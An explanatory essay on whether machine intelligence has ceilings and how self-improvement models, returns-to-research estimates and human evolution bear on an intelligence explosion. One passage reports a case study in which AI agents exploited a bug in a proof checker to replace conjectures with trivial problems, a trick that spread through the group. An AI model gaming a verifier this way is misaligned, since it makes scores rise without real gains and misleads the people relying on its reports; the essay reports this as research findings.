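- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
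- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 10 is the correct answer on the test. Universal intelligence similarly gives more weight to success in environments with short descriptions.

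Suppose that only three environments exist, with shortest descriptions of one, two and three bits. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in them has a universal intelligence of 0.3 + 0.125 + 0.025, or 0.45. Perfect scores would give the maximum, 0.875.

When all the environments are included, a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and simpler ones as more probable. After each observation it updates the probabilities using Solomonoff's method, which Hall cited in favour of universality. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Even AIXI doesn't get a perfect score everywhere, because it has to find out which environment it is in. No computer can run it, since no program can compute K for every environment. On this definition,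 then, intelligence has an upper limit, and every real machine is below it.

However, the limit comes partly from Legg and Hutter's choice to cap the total reward in each environment at 1. They did this so that they could add up the results without first deciding how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Because of the cap, the score would have a maximum even if there were no limit to what an agent could achieve.

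Small differences in a score with a maximum can also correspond to very large differences in what agents can do. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent must get every one right. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task in about 0.003 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds in about 37 per cent of attempts, which is almost 14,000 times as often. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds in about 90 per cent of attempts. An increase of less than a tenth of the per-step scale therefore takes the agent from almost always failing the task to usually succeeding.

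Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses chess to show that whether intelligence explodes can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a perfect chess program has an intelligence of 1 and real programs approach 1 by a fixed date, there is no explosion on that scale. But if each score I is converted to 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.9 scores 10, a program at 0.99 scores 100, and the score goes to infinity as the date approaches. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, because a tiny gain on it means only a tiny gain in play. But he allows that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a minute advantage could decide which of them survives or holds power, much as a split second can decide a race.

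### How much the universal scale can bear

The weights depend on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Changing the language changes each description's length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This difference matters more here than in many other uses because the formula puts length in an exponent. A 100-bit translator could change the relative weight of an environment by a factor of about 10^30.

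In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. They concluded that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective". The measure still has a maximum under each choice of language, but people who choose different languages can disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent and how close either is to the maximum.

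*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that principle, the formula has no justification for favouring simple environments. In practice, a test could sample some environments and replace K with a computable measure, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building such a test is not straightforward.

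Nobody knows where people stand on the scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score very highly, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human sense organs. The measure therefore shows clearly whether intelligence has a ceiling, but it is almost no help in estimating how far above human ability that ceiling is.

### Speed and intelligence

Chalmers and Hall both distinguished speed from intelligence. Everitt and colleagues describe Walsh's illustration of the difference, in which a dog thinks faster and faster but never beats a decent human player at chess.

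Hutter examines the difference between speed and intelligence by imagining a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world while computers keep getting faster. If the extra computing power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If the speed rises quickly enough, their endless future could fit into a finite amount of outside time. People outside would see more and more activity until they could no longer follow it. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a highly advanced society might look like static to outsiders. Speed would explode, but neither the inhabitants nor the outsiders would necessarily observe an explosion of intelligence.

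If the extra computing power instead supports more inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of minds involved in a decision and its quality.

Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to think about each observation, so it should decide better, although there may be a limit to how much it can get out of a fixed amount of information. Speeding up only the environment gives the agent more information for each decision but less time to think about it.

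Extra thinking time helps only a mind that has a method for using it. A chess program searches further ahead if it has longer to think, but Walsh's dog has no method that more time would improve. Present AI systems fall somewhere between the two. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that language models do better with more computing per question, but that the benefit levels off fairly quickly. Faster chips alone would therefore not let such systems improve without limit.

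### A proof that designers outrank their creations

Samuel Alexander, a mathematical logician, reached a much stronger conclusion by measuring intelligence differently. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers comes the first infinite ordinal, ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. After all of those comes ω · 2, and the sequence continues with ever larger ordinals.

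In Alexander's system, computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. If a program prints only programs that stand for ordinals, it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of those. For example, a program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. Alexander links ordinals to intelligence because reaching larger and larger ones requires the ability to spot the pattern in everything so far and go beyond it. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a correct program.

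Suppose machine A knows machine B's complete code and knows that B never asserts anything false. A can write a program that prints every program that B will ever assert stands for an ordinal. Because A knows that B is right about all of them, it knows that the program it wrote also stands for an ordinal, one larger than all of B's. So A's level is higher than B's.

If designers always know this much about their creations, a machine can never design its superior. Each new generation has a lower level than the one before, and since no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, the chain must end after finitely many generations. This last result doesn't depend on accepting ordinals as a measure of intelligence, because it only concerns what each designer knows about its creation.

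The proof is correct for the agents it describes, but those agents are very unlike real machines because they know every logical consequence of what they know and have unlimited time to work through it. Deep Blue's programmers knew its code but could not have beaten it at chess, because they could not carry out its calculations in their heads. Similarly, a designer with limited time can know the code of a machine that reasons about mathematics and still be unable to outperform it.

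The condition about truthfulness also fails. A developer has a complete copy of a neural network's weights but cannot establish that the network will never make a false mathematical claim. A better successor could be mostly reliable without that guarantee.

Alexander also considers a machine that learns from the world after its creation. He replies that it will have made only finitely many observations at any moment, so someone could pass them all on to the designer. But if nobody does, the designer lacks the knowledge that the proof requires. He also suggests that the proof would not apply if two designers each wrote part of a machine and kept that part secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the machine could be more intelligent than both. He presents the result as grounds for scepticism about an intelligence explosion but accepts that it does not rule one out.

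Alexander's scale has no top score because there is no largest ordinal that a program can represent. He points out that, on this scale, a master agent could design better and better agents forever while keeping them all below itself. If their levels were 1, 2, 3 and so on, they would all be below an agent at level ω.

### Limits from mathematics and from the tasks

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, a result known as the "no free lunch" theorem. Prediction has a similar limit. Half of the possible continuations of a string of zeros and ones begin with a zero and half with a one, so no method of guessing the next digit beats a coin toss if every continuation counts equally. The theorem rules out a method that is better than all others on every problem, but it didn't prevent humans from surpassing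 worms, and it doesn't prevent machines from greatly surpassing humans in the real world, which has regularities that a learner can exploit.

**Logic.** No program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, and any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. Greater intelligence would not free an AI system from these limits, and if human thinking is computable, they apply to people too. We can't infer from either result how many provable theorems a machine could find that people have missed.

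**Computational hardness.** For some problems, every known method of finding an exact solution takes vastly more time as the problem grows. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Brute force therefore can't solve large problems of this kind exactly, but Genewein and colleagues emphasise that good approximations often take little computation. They argue that predicting what a superintelligent system could not do requires knowing which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and theory offers much less help with that. Many hardness results also rest on unproven conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of one of these, the exponential time hypothesis. If one of them holds up, some of those limits will need revising, although the problems could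 still be very hard.

Chess, like noughts and crosses, has a perfect strategy that no amount of intelligence could improve on, but finding it by searching every line of play is far beyond any existing computer. Hutter thinks the universe might hold enough matter for a perfect chess player but probably not for a perfect Go player. Such limits apply to particular tasks, and a system that has reached one can still improve at other tasks. Benchmarks can therefore mislead, because scores have to stop rising once a system gets everything right.

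**Chaos.** In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If the error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more exact would extend a useful forecast by only about twenty days. No amount of intelligence can make up for the missing information, so an AI system might never be able to forecast the weather on a given day a year ahead. But an agent can often achieve its goal without a long forecast by acting, looking at the result and correcting its course, as a pilot does when landing an aircraft in gusty wind.

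### Limits from physics

Computing takes energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A machine running on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Hutter cites estimates that put the brain's computing capacity at between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second. Even at the higher figure, the energy limit allows about 700,000 erasures for every operation. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how best to count operations in a brain, but the limit is clearly far above the brain's estimated capacity. A machine can also use more than 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre has 50 million times as much power. Since the limit applies only to erasing information, computing methods that erase less could in theory do more with the same energy.

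Genewein and colleagues list other physical limits, including how fast computation can run and how much information a region of space can hold. The speed of light matters most to very large systems. A signal needs over 40 milliseconds to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, so a computer of that size could not use all its parts to make a decision within a millisecond. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately also take time, as does moving matter to build things.

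These limits rule out infinite intelligence in a finite region, at least if intelligence requires computation. Chalmers accepted that they also rule out singular growth that goes on forever. But Hutter observes that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would still produce a vastly different world.

### From human level to superintelligence

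*From AGI to ASI* covers many of these limits alongside more immediate obstacles. Legg and Hutter co-wrote it, so its use of universal intelligence is not independent support for that measure. The paper uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a system about as capable as a typical person at most mental tasks. To count as ASI, artificial superintelligence, a system would have to outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

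Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near the human level, at least if groups of AI systems count as well as individual ones. Their main reason is that digital minds have advantages that grow with computing power. They can take in information and think faster, hold more in memory, move to better hardware, copy themselves exactly and share what they learn directly. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical systems gains by working together, so Salvaggio's worry about copies still applies.

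Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing and data, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating systems, and recursive self-improvement. All four could run into what they call frictions, which might slow progress or stop it for years but would not be limits on intelligence itself. High-quality text for training could run out. The cost of chips and electricity could rise faster than the income from AI. Each new discovery could take more research than the last, and governments or the public could force a slowdown. For each friction, they suggest something that might counter it. For example, systems can generate their own training data by practising in simulations, and a developer can add artificial researchers far more quickly than a university can train human ones.

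The evaluation problem is harder to counter. To improve, a system needs a verifier that can tell better work from worse, and reliable verifiers become scarce once the work surpasses what people can judge. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents worked on increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a conjecture for a trivial problem. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. When a verifier can be exploited like this, scores can keep rising without any gain in ability. This could stall self-improvement at almost any level, including near the human level.

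The abstraction barrier, as the report calls it, is the proposal that comes closest to a ceiling at the human level. Today's models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. They may be excellent at combining those concepts but unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained on an enormous amount of text, but only with scientific knowledge from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

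This is a thought experiment, not a result, and no individual human of that period could have done it either. It took generations of people making observations, inventing concepts and testing them. If the barrier is real, it applies to systems that learn mainly from human records. A system that experimented on the world might get past it, though only as fast as the experiments allowed. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of AI systems could surpass people even if every member stayed near the human level.

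Ceilings therefore exist on most definitions of intelligence, but none found so far lies at the human level. A ceiling there would be a strange coincidence, because human brain size reflects limits on food and the width of the birth canal, and has no known connection to the limits of logic or energy. Hutter sees no good argument that people are near the top of even the biological scale. He doubts that humans are already close to the best achievable at pursuing their goals, but "cannot rule it out."

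## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Even if the limit on machine intelligence is far above human ability, progress toward it could speed up or slow down. Mathematical models examine whether each round of improvement would help enough with the next to keep progress from slowing. Most of them adapt the semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, technology grows at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing, because good ideas become harder to find. Models of self-improvement replace the researchers with AI systems.

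### The standard model

The central equation gives the speed of progress:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for software efficiency, or how much useful work a system gets out of a given amount of compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
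- λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same team can achieve by about 29 per cent.

With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, technology keeps improving but every doubling takes longer than the last. AI changes this because better software supplies more researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research. Research labour is then the available compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

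dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Modellers often hold compute fixed, since chips and power stations take longer to build than software. Each doubling of A then doubles the research labour, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, but also uses up easy ideas, which slows progress by a factor of 2^β. So the growth rate rises only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 0.6.

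| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 14.8 months |
| Third doubling | 10.4 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 78 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 7.5 years | 30 years |
| Long run | Infinite after about 15 years | Ever slower, but never stops |

In the first case, A's growth accelerates slowly for a long time. A thousandfold gain takes 7.5 years, compared with ten years if A doubled every year. But each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only about 15 years in total. A has doubled about 40 times after 14 years, and all the remaining doublings occur in the last 11 months.

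In the second case, each round of improvement yields too little to sustain the next, but A still has no upper limit. The model doesn't include a ceiling, so it can't be evidence that none exists. Ord points out that the lack of a limit is a by-product of the simple formula, and that more flexible equations easily produce growth that levels off.

Authors use the letter r for two different quantities, so their results are easy to confuse. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Others use it for the ratio λ/β, which is 1.2 in the first case and about 0.67 in the second. The threshold is 1 for both quantities, but away from it their values can differ widely. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the exponent is 1.4 and the ratio is 3. The estimates of returns to research below use the ratio, which is roughly the number of times A doubles when cumulative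 research effort doubles.

### Accelerating growth need not be singular

In the standard model, growth that keeps accelerating is always singular, meaning that it passes every finite level before a fixed date. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. If ideas spread among AI researchers so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, the speed of progress is proportional to A × log(A). A then eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. Kurzweil thought this formula more plausible than the singular ones because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

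Few formulas behave this way, so Ord treats the case as a curiosity until he brings in the generation time. The standard equation assumes that every gain, however small, immediately helps to produce the next. Real developers have to design, train and test a system before it can contribute anything, so improvement comes in steps. Ord proves that growth in steps is singular only if it meets two conditions:

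1. The generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Rounds of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months qualify, because the series never adds up to more than 24 months. Rounds of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months don't, because that series eventually exceeds any total.
2. The gains have no finite total. Adding one unit every round is enough. Adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 is not.

Far exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. A system that starts with an ability of 2 and squares it every year would reach 65,536 in four years, but its ability would always remain finite. A system that gains only one unit per round would pass every finite level within two years if the first round took 12 months and each later round took half as long as the one before.

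Ray Solomonoff, whose method of prediction Hall and Hutter both drew on, published an early model of this kind in 1985. In it, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four years, by the same arithmetic as in Chalmers's example.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that the speed doesn't have to double with each generation for the total time to stay finite. If computers of the second generation run 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the fourth 16 times, the whole series takes about 3.3 years. If they run only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, the generations take 24, 12, 8 and 6 months, and the total grows without limit.

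With a minimum generation time, computer speed in Solomonoff's model eventually grows exponentially instead of becoming infinite after four years. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed grows 16-fold a year, and after ten years they are more than 500 million times as fast as at the start.

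Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. An AI system might improve its scaffold in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same. He therefore considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI systems replace people and the rounds get shorter, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off as the systems approach some ceiling.

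### More labour or smarter labour

Ord warns that a model in which A measures efficiency is not a model of growing intelligence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines efficiency by the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. On one simple measure, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Developers can now train a weak model much faster, but this does not mean that AI has become 700 times more intelligent.

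Ord calls the process in such models a "labour explosion". He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive. But this approach does not model the intelligence explosion itself.

Part of the difficulty is finding something to measure. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long a skilled person needs. Ord observes that this number could go to infinity, which would only mean that the system had become perfectly reliable at that kind of task. The system might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity. He also finds that some conclusions hold despite the changes of scale that Walsh warned about. For example, if a score passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm.

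Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Because only the narrow ones have to feed back into research, a company's algorithms could improve faster and faster while its models gained little at work that is hard to check. But the two might be linked, since a system trying only to do well on benchmarks could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

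### Estimates of the returns to research

The standard model predicts an explosion if λ/β is above 1 and a slowdown if it is below 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates this ratio for five kinds of software.

Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They worked out how much less computing each new version needed to play at the same strength, and compared this with the number of tests the project ran each day. The estimated return was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so they couldn't rule out a value of 1. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing, a common shortcut, gives 2.4. The choice of statistical method can therefore put the estimate for the same program below the threshold of 1 or far above it.

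For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over a period of four to 21 years, which amounts to one observation per field. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject and used Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with prior assumptions about plausible values.

| Software | Central estimate of λ/β | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
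| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed to learn a task) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning under constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether logical conditions are compatible) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes a slowdown. Erdil and colleagues warn that the results also depend on how they measured effort and on the prior assumptions. None of the five kinds of software is a large language model. For Stockfish, they counted tests rather than hours of thought, so the estimate is a better guide to the value of extra experiments than to the value of extra researchers.

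These figures have been influential. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes a return of 1.25 from them and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β. If that range is centred on the model's default value, the return could range from about 0.4 to 4. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), add estimates of the initial speed-up from automation and of the distance to the limits of software. Both works rely heavily on the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

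*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses more recent data on AI and a richer model, in which AI research consists of many tasks that are all necessary. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do any new tasks, the tasks that only people can do slow down the rest, while if it only learns to do more tasks, the same compute has to be spread over more work. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends on whether the lower of the two returns, to efficiency or to capability, is high enough.

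The paper estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. It bases the capability figure on METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months. The author ran the model many times, sampling values for the uncertain inputs, and found an explosion in 49 per cent of runs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of runs.

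An explosion in this model can begin very slowly. If the weaker return is 1.07, a tenfold increase in total research effort raises the long-run growth rate by only about 17 per cent. Whether an explosion occurs also depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the speed of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

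### Whether experiments hold up the research

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* examines how much a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back AI researchers. It estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits how much research they can do. For example, if labour and compute have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would do only twice as much research as the original team with the same compute.

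In that situation, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. The paper calls this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI. In the intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, an explosion with equal weights requires λ to be more than twice β. The accelerating example in the first table doesn't meet this condition, so it would slow down, with successive doublings taking 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months.

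The paper estimates the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If research depends on the raw amount of compute, this implies an elasticity of 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. But researchers may need to run experiments nearly as large as the latest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. On this assumption the estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

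The data are not enough to show which of the two versions is right, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The companies don't publish their research compute, so the paper assumes that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report on OpenAI in 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, with experiments taking the rest. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

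One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need and could continue to do so. This reply holds if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, but it doesn't help if every experiment must match the largest models, because the same algorithms also make those models more powerful. The dispute therefore depends largely on how well results from small experiments predict results at full scale. If AI systems are better than human researchers at making such predictions, they could get more out of the same compute.

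Training compute could also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, an algorithm designed for a huge training run gives no benefit until someone has enough compute for that run, so better algorithms would stop raising capability soon after compute stopped growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

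Companies could test the experimental bottleneck directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour, which would cost less than human labour. An even cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

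Cunningham and colleagues combine these ideas into a condition that a company could check. They ask whether AI capabilities could keep accelerating without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. This happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- **The return to research.** They take this to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
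- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises the score by about 6.5 points.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much each extra point increases effective research effort. They have almost no direct evidence on it.

For the product to reach 1, each point has to increase research effort by at least 15 per cent. To estimate the actual figure roughly, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models that are 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain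 is only about 9 per cent per point, which makes the product roughly 0.56. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent makes it look. The return to research was calculated by dividing one growth rate by another, the same shortcut that gave a figure three times too high for Stockfish. The main unknown is again the speed of efficiency progress. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, as one estimate cited in the paper has it, instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point and the feedback is already strong enough. Another cited estimate, of 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. The threshold would also rise if research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. They may be,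 since OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in six months in the share of its research compute that goes to AI coding.

Revenue could add to the feedback, since better AI brings in more money to spend on chips and data, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues take their method for combining such loops from a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors, who model AI as one part of a network of industries. Loops that are too weak to accelerate growth on their own can do so together. For example, if the software loop has a strength of 0.5 and two economic loops have strengths of 0.3 each, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. The economic loops are slower, though, because they depend on investment and construction.

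### What early measurements cannot settle

Even if a company measured its own feedback perfectly for a year and found that growth was accelerating, it couldn't tell whether an explosion had begun. Ord explains that singular growth depends on the whole future course of the process, and that a strong year can come before a slowdown, or a weak one before a rapid rise. For example, if monthly growth rates went from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would accelerate forever but never become singular. Ord accepts that measured acceleration is some evidence for an explosion, but thinks it should carry limited weight unless there are independent reasons to trust a particular formula.

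Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a related reason. AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than with others, so progress will speed up only until the parts it helps less become the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

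Near the threshold, small errors in the inputs can reverse the result. In the first table, increasing β from 0.5 to 0.7 would turn acceleration into a slowdown. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues could only place β between 0.22 and 4.05, and λ between 0.29 and 6.02. Their ratio is easier to estimate than either number alone, but its range also includes 1.

More data would narrow these ranges, but measuring growth rates can't settle some of the models' assumptions. The standard equation starts from the point at which AI systems can do all the research, so it can't show whether they will ever reach it. It also assumes that λ and β stay the same as the technology changes. A new kind of AI could provide a new supply of easy ideas, and the last few research tasks could be much harder to automate than the rest. Ord recommends that leading developers report their generation times, especially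 for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. A developer can time a round of improvement without first deciding how to measure intelligence, and if the rounds stop getting shorter, growth can't be singular, however large the gains are.

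## What animals, human culture and the history of science show

Over several million years, evolution turned ape-like brains into human ones. Then people whose brains had hardly changed went from stone tools to spacecraft by learning from one another. The first process is a rough guide to what an AI system might gain from redesigning itself, and the second to what it might gain from taking part in human society. But the two processes overlapped, and researchers disagree about how much each contributed to human abilities.

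### Humans, chimpanzees and Neanderthals

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brain processes information rather than from its size. Natural selection can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, the path from *Australopithecus*, an early relative, to modern humans would probably have been much shorter.

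Hall cited the Neanderthals' large brains and almost unchanging tools. Their skulls were longer and lower than ours, which suggests that parts of their brains had different proportions, but no brain tissue survives to show how their brains worked. Some human relatives had very large brains half a million years ago but left far fewer kinds of tools than later people did.

Chimpanzees learn from one another too. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group in which several animals' separate explorations combined into a new technique, which others then learned. But people seem to pay more attention than chimpanzees to how someone makes a thing, so they copy it more accurately. They can then improve on it and pass on the improved version. *Eureka!*, a review of research on innovation, calls this "cultural ratcheting".

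### Better brains or accumulated culture

Yudkowsky thinks that modest changes in brains produced a very large change in power. Evolution made these changes through random mutation, without foresight. He sees no sign that each gain took much longer than the last. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, for example, did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

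He also argues from energy use. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were of little use, evolution would favour saving the energy, and brains would shrink. They grew instead, so better brain designs must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

This is good evidence against steeply diminishing returns up to the human level of intelligence. It is weaker evidence about higher levels, and Yudkowsky accepts that the benefits of larger brains may have levelled off in recent evolution. He also acknowledges a selection effect, since only places where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to observe the outcome.

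Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, gives much more of the credit to culture. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that societies and social networks act as "collective brains". New ideas come from luck, from combining old ideas and from small improvements. The rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how faithfully they pass on skills and how much their ideas vary. Henrich (2009) had earlier concluded from historical and archaeological cases that revolutionary insights by individuals usually play little part in invention. If so, a brilliant mind would make little progress on its own.

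### An experiment with totem poles

*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) tested the cultural explanation with 300 students and a 45-minute computer game. Players started with six raw materials and could combine up to four at a time. A successful combination produced a new item, which they could use in further combinations. Building a totem pole earned most of the points, but it required logs, and making a log took at least eight discoveries.

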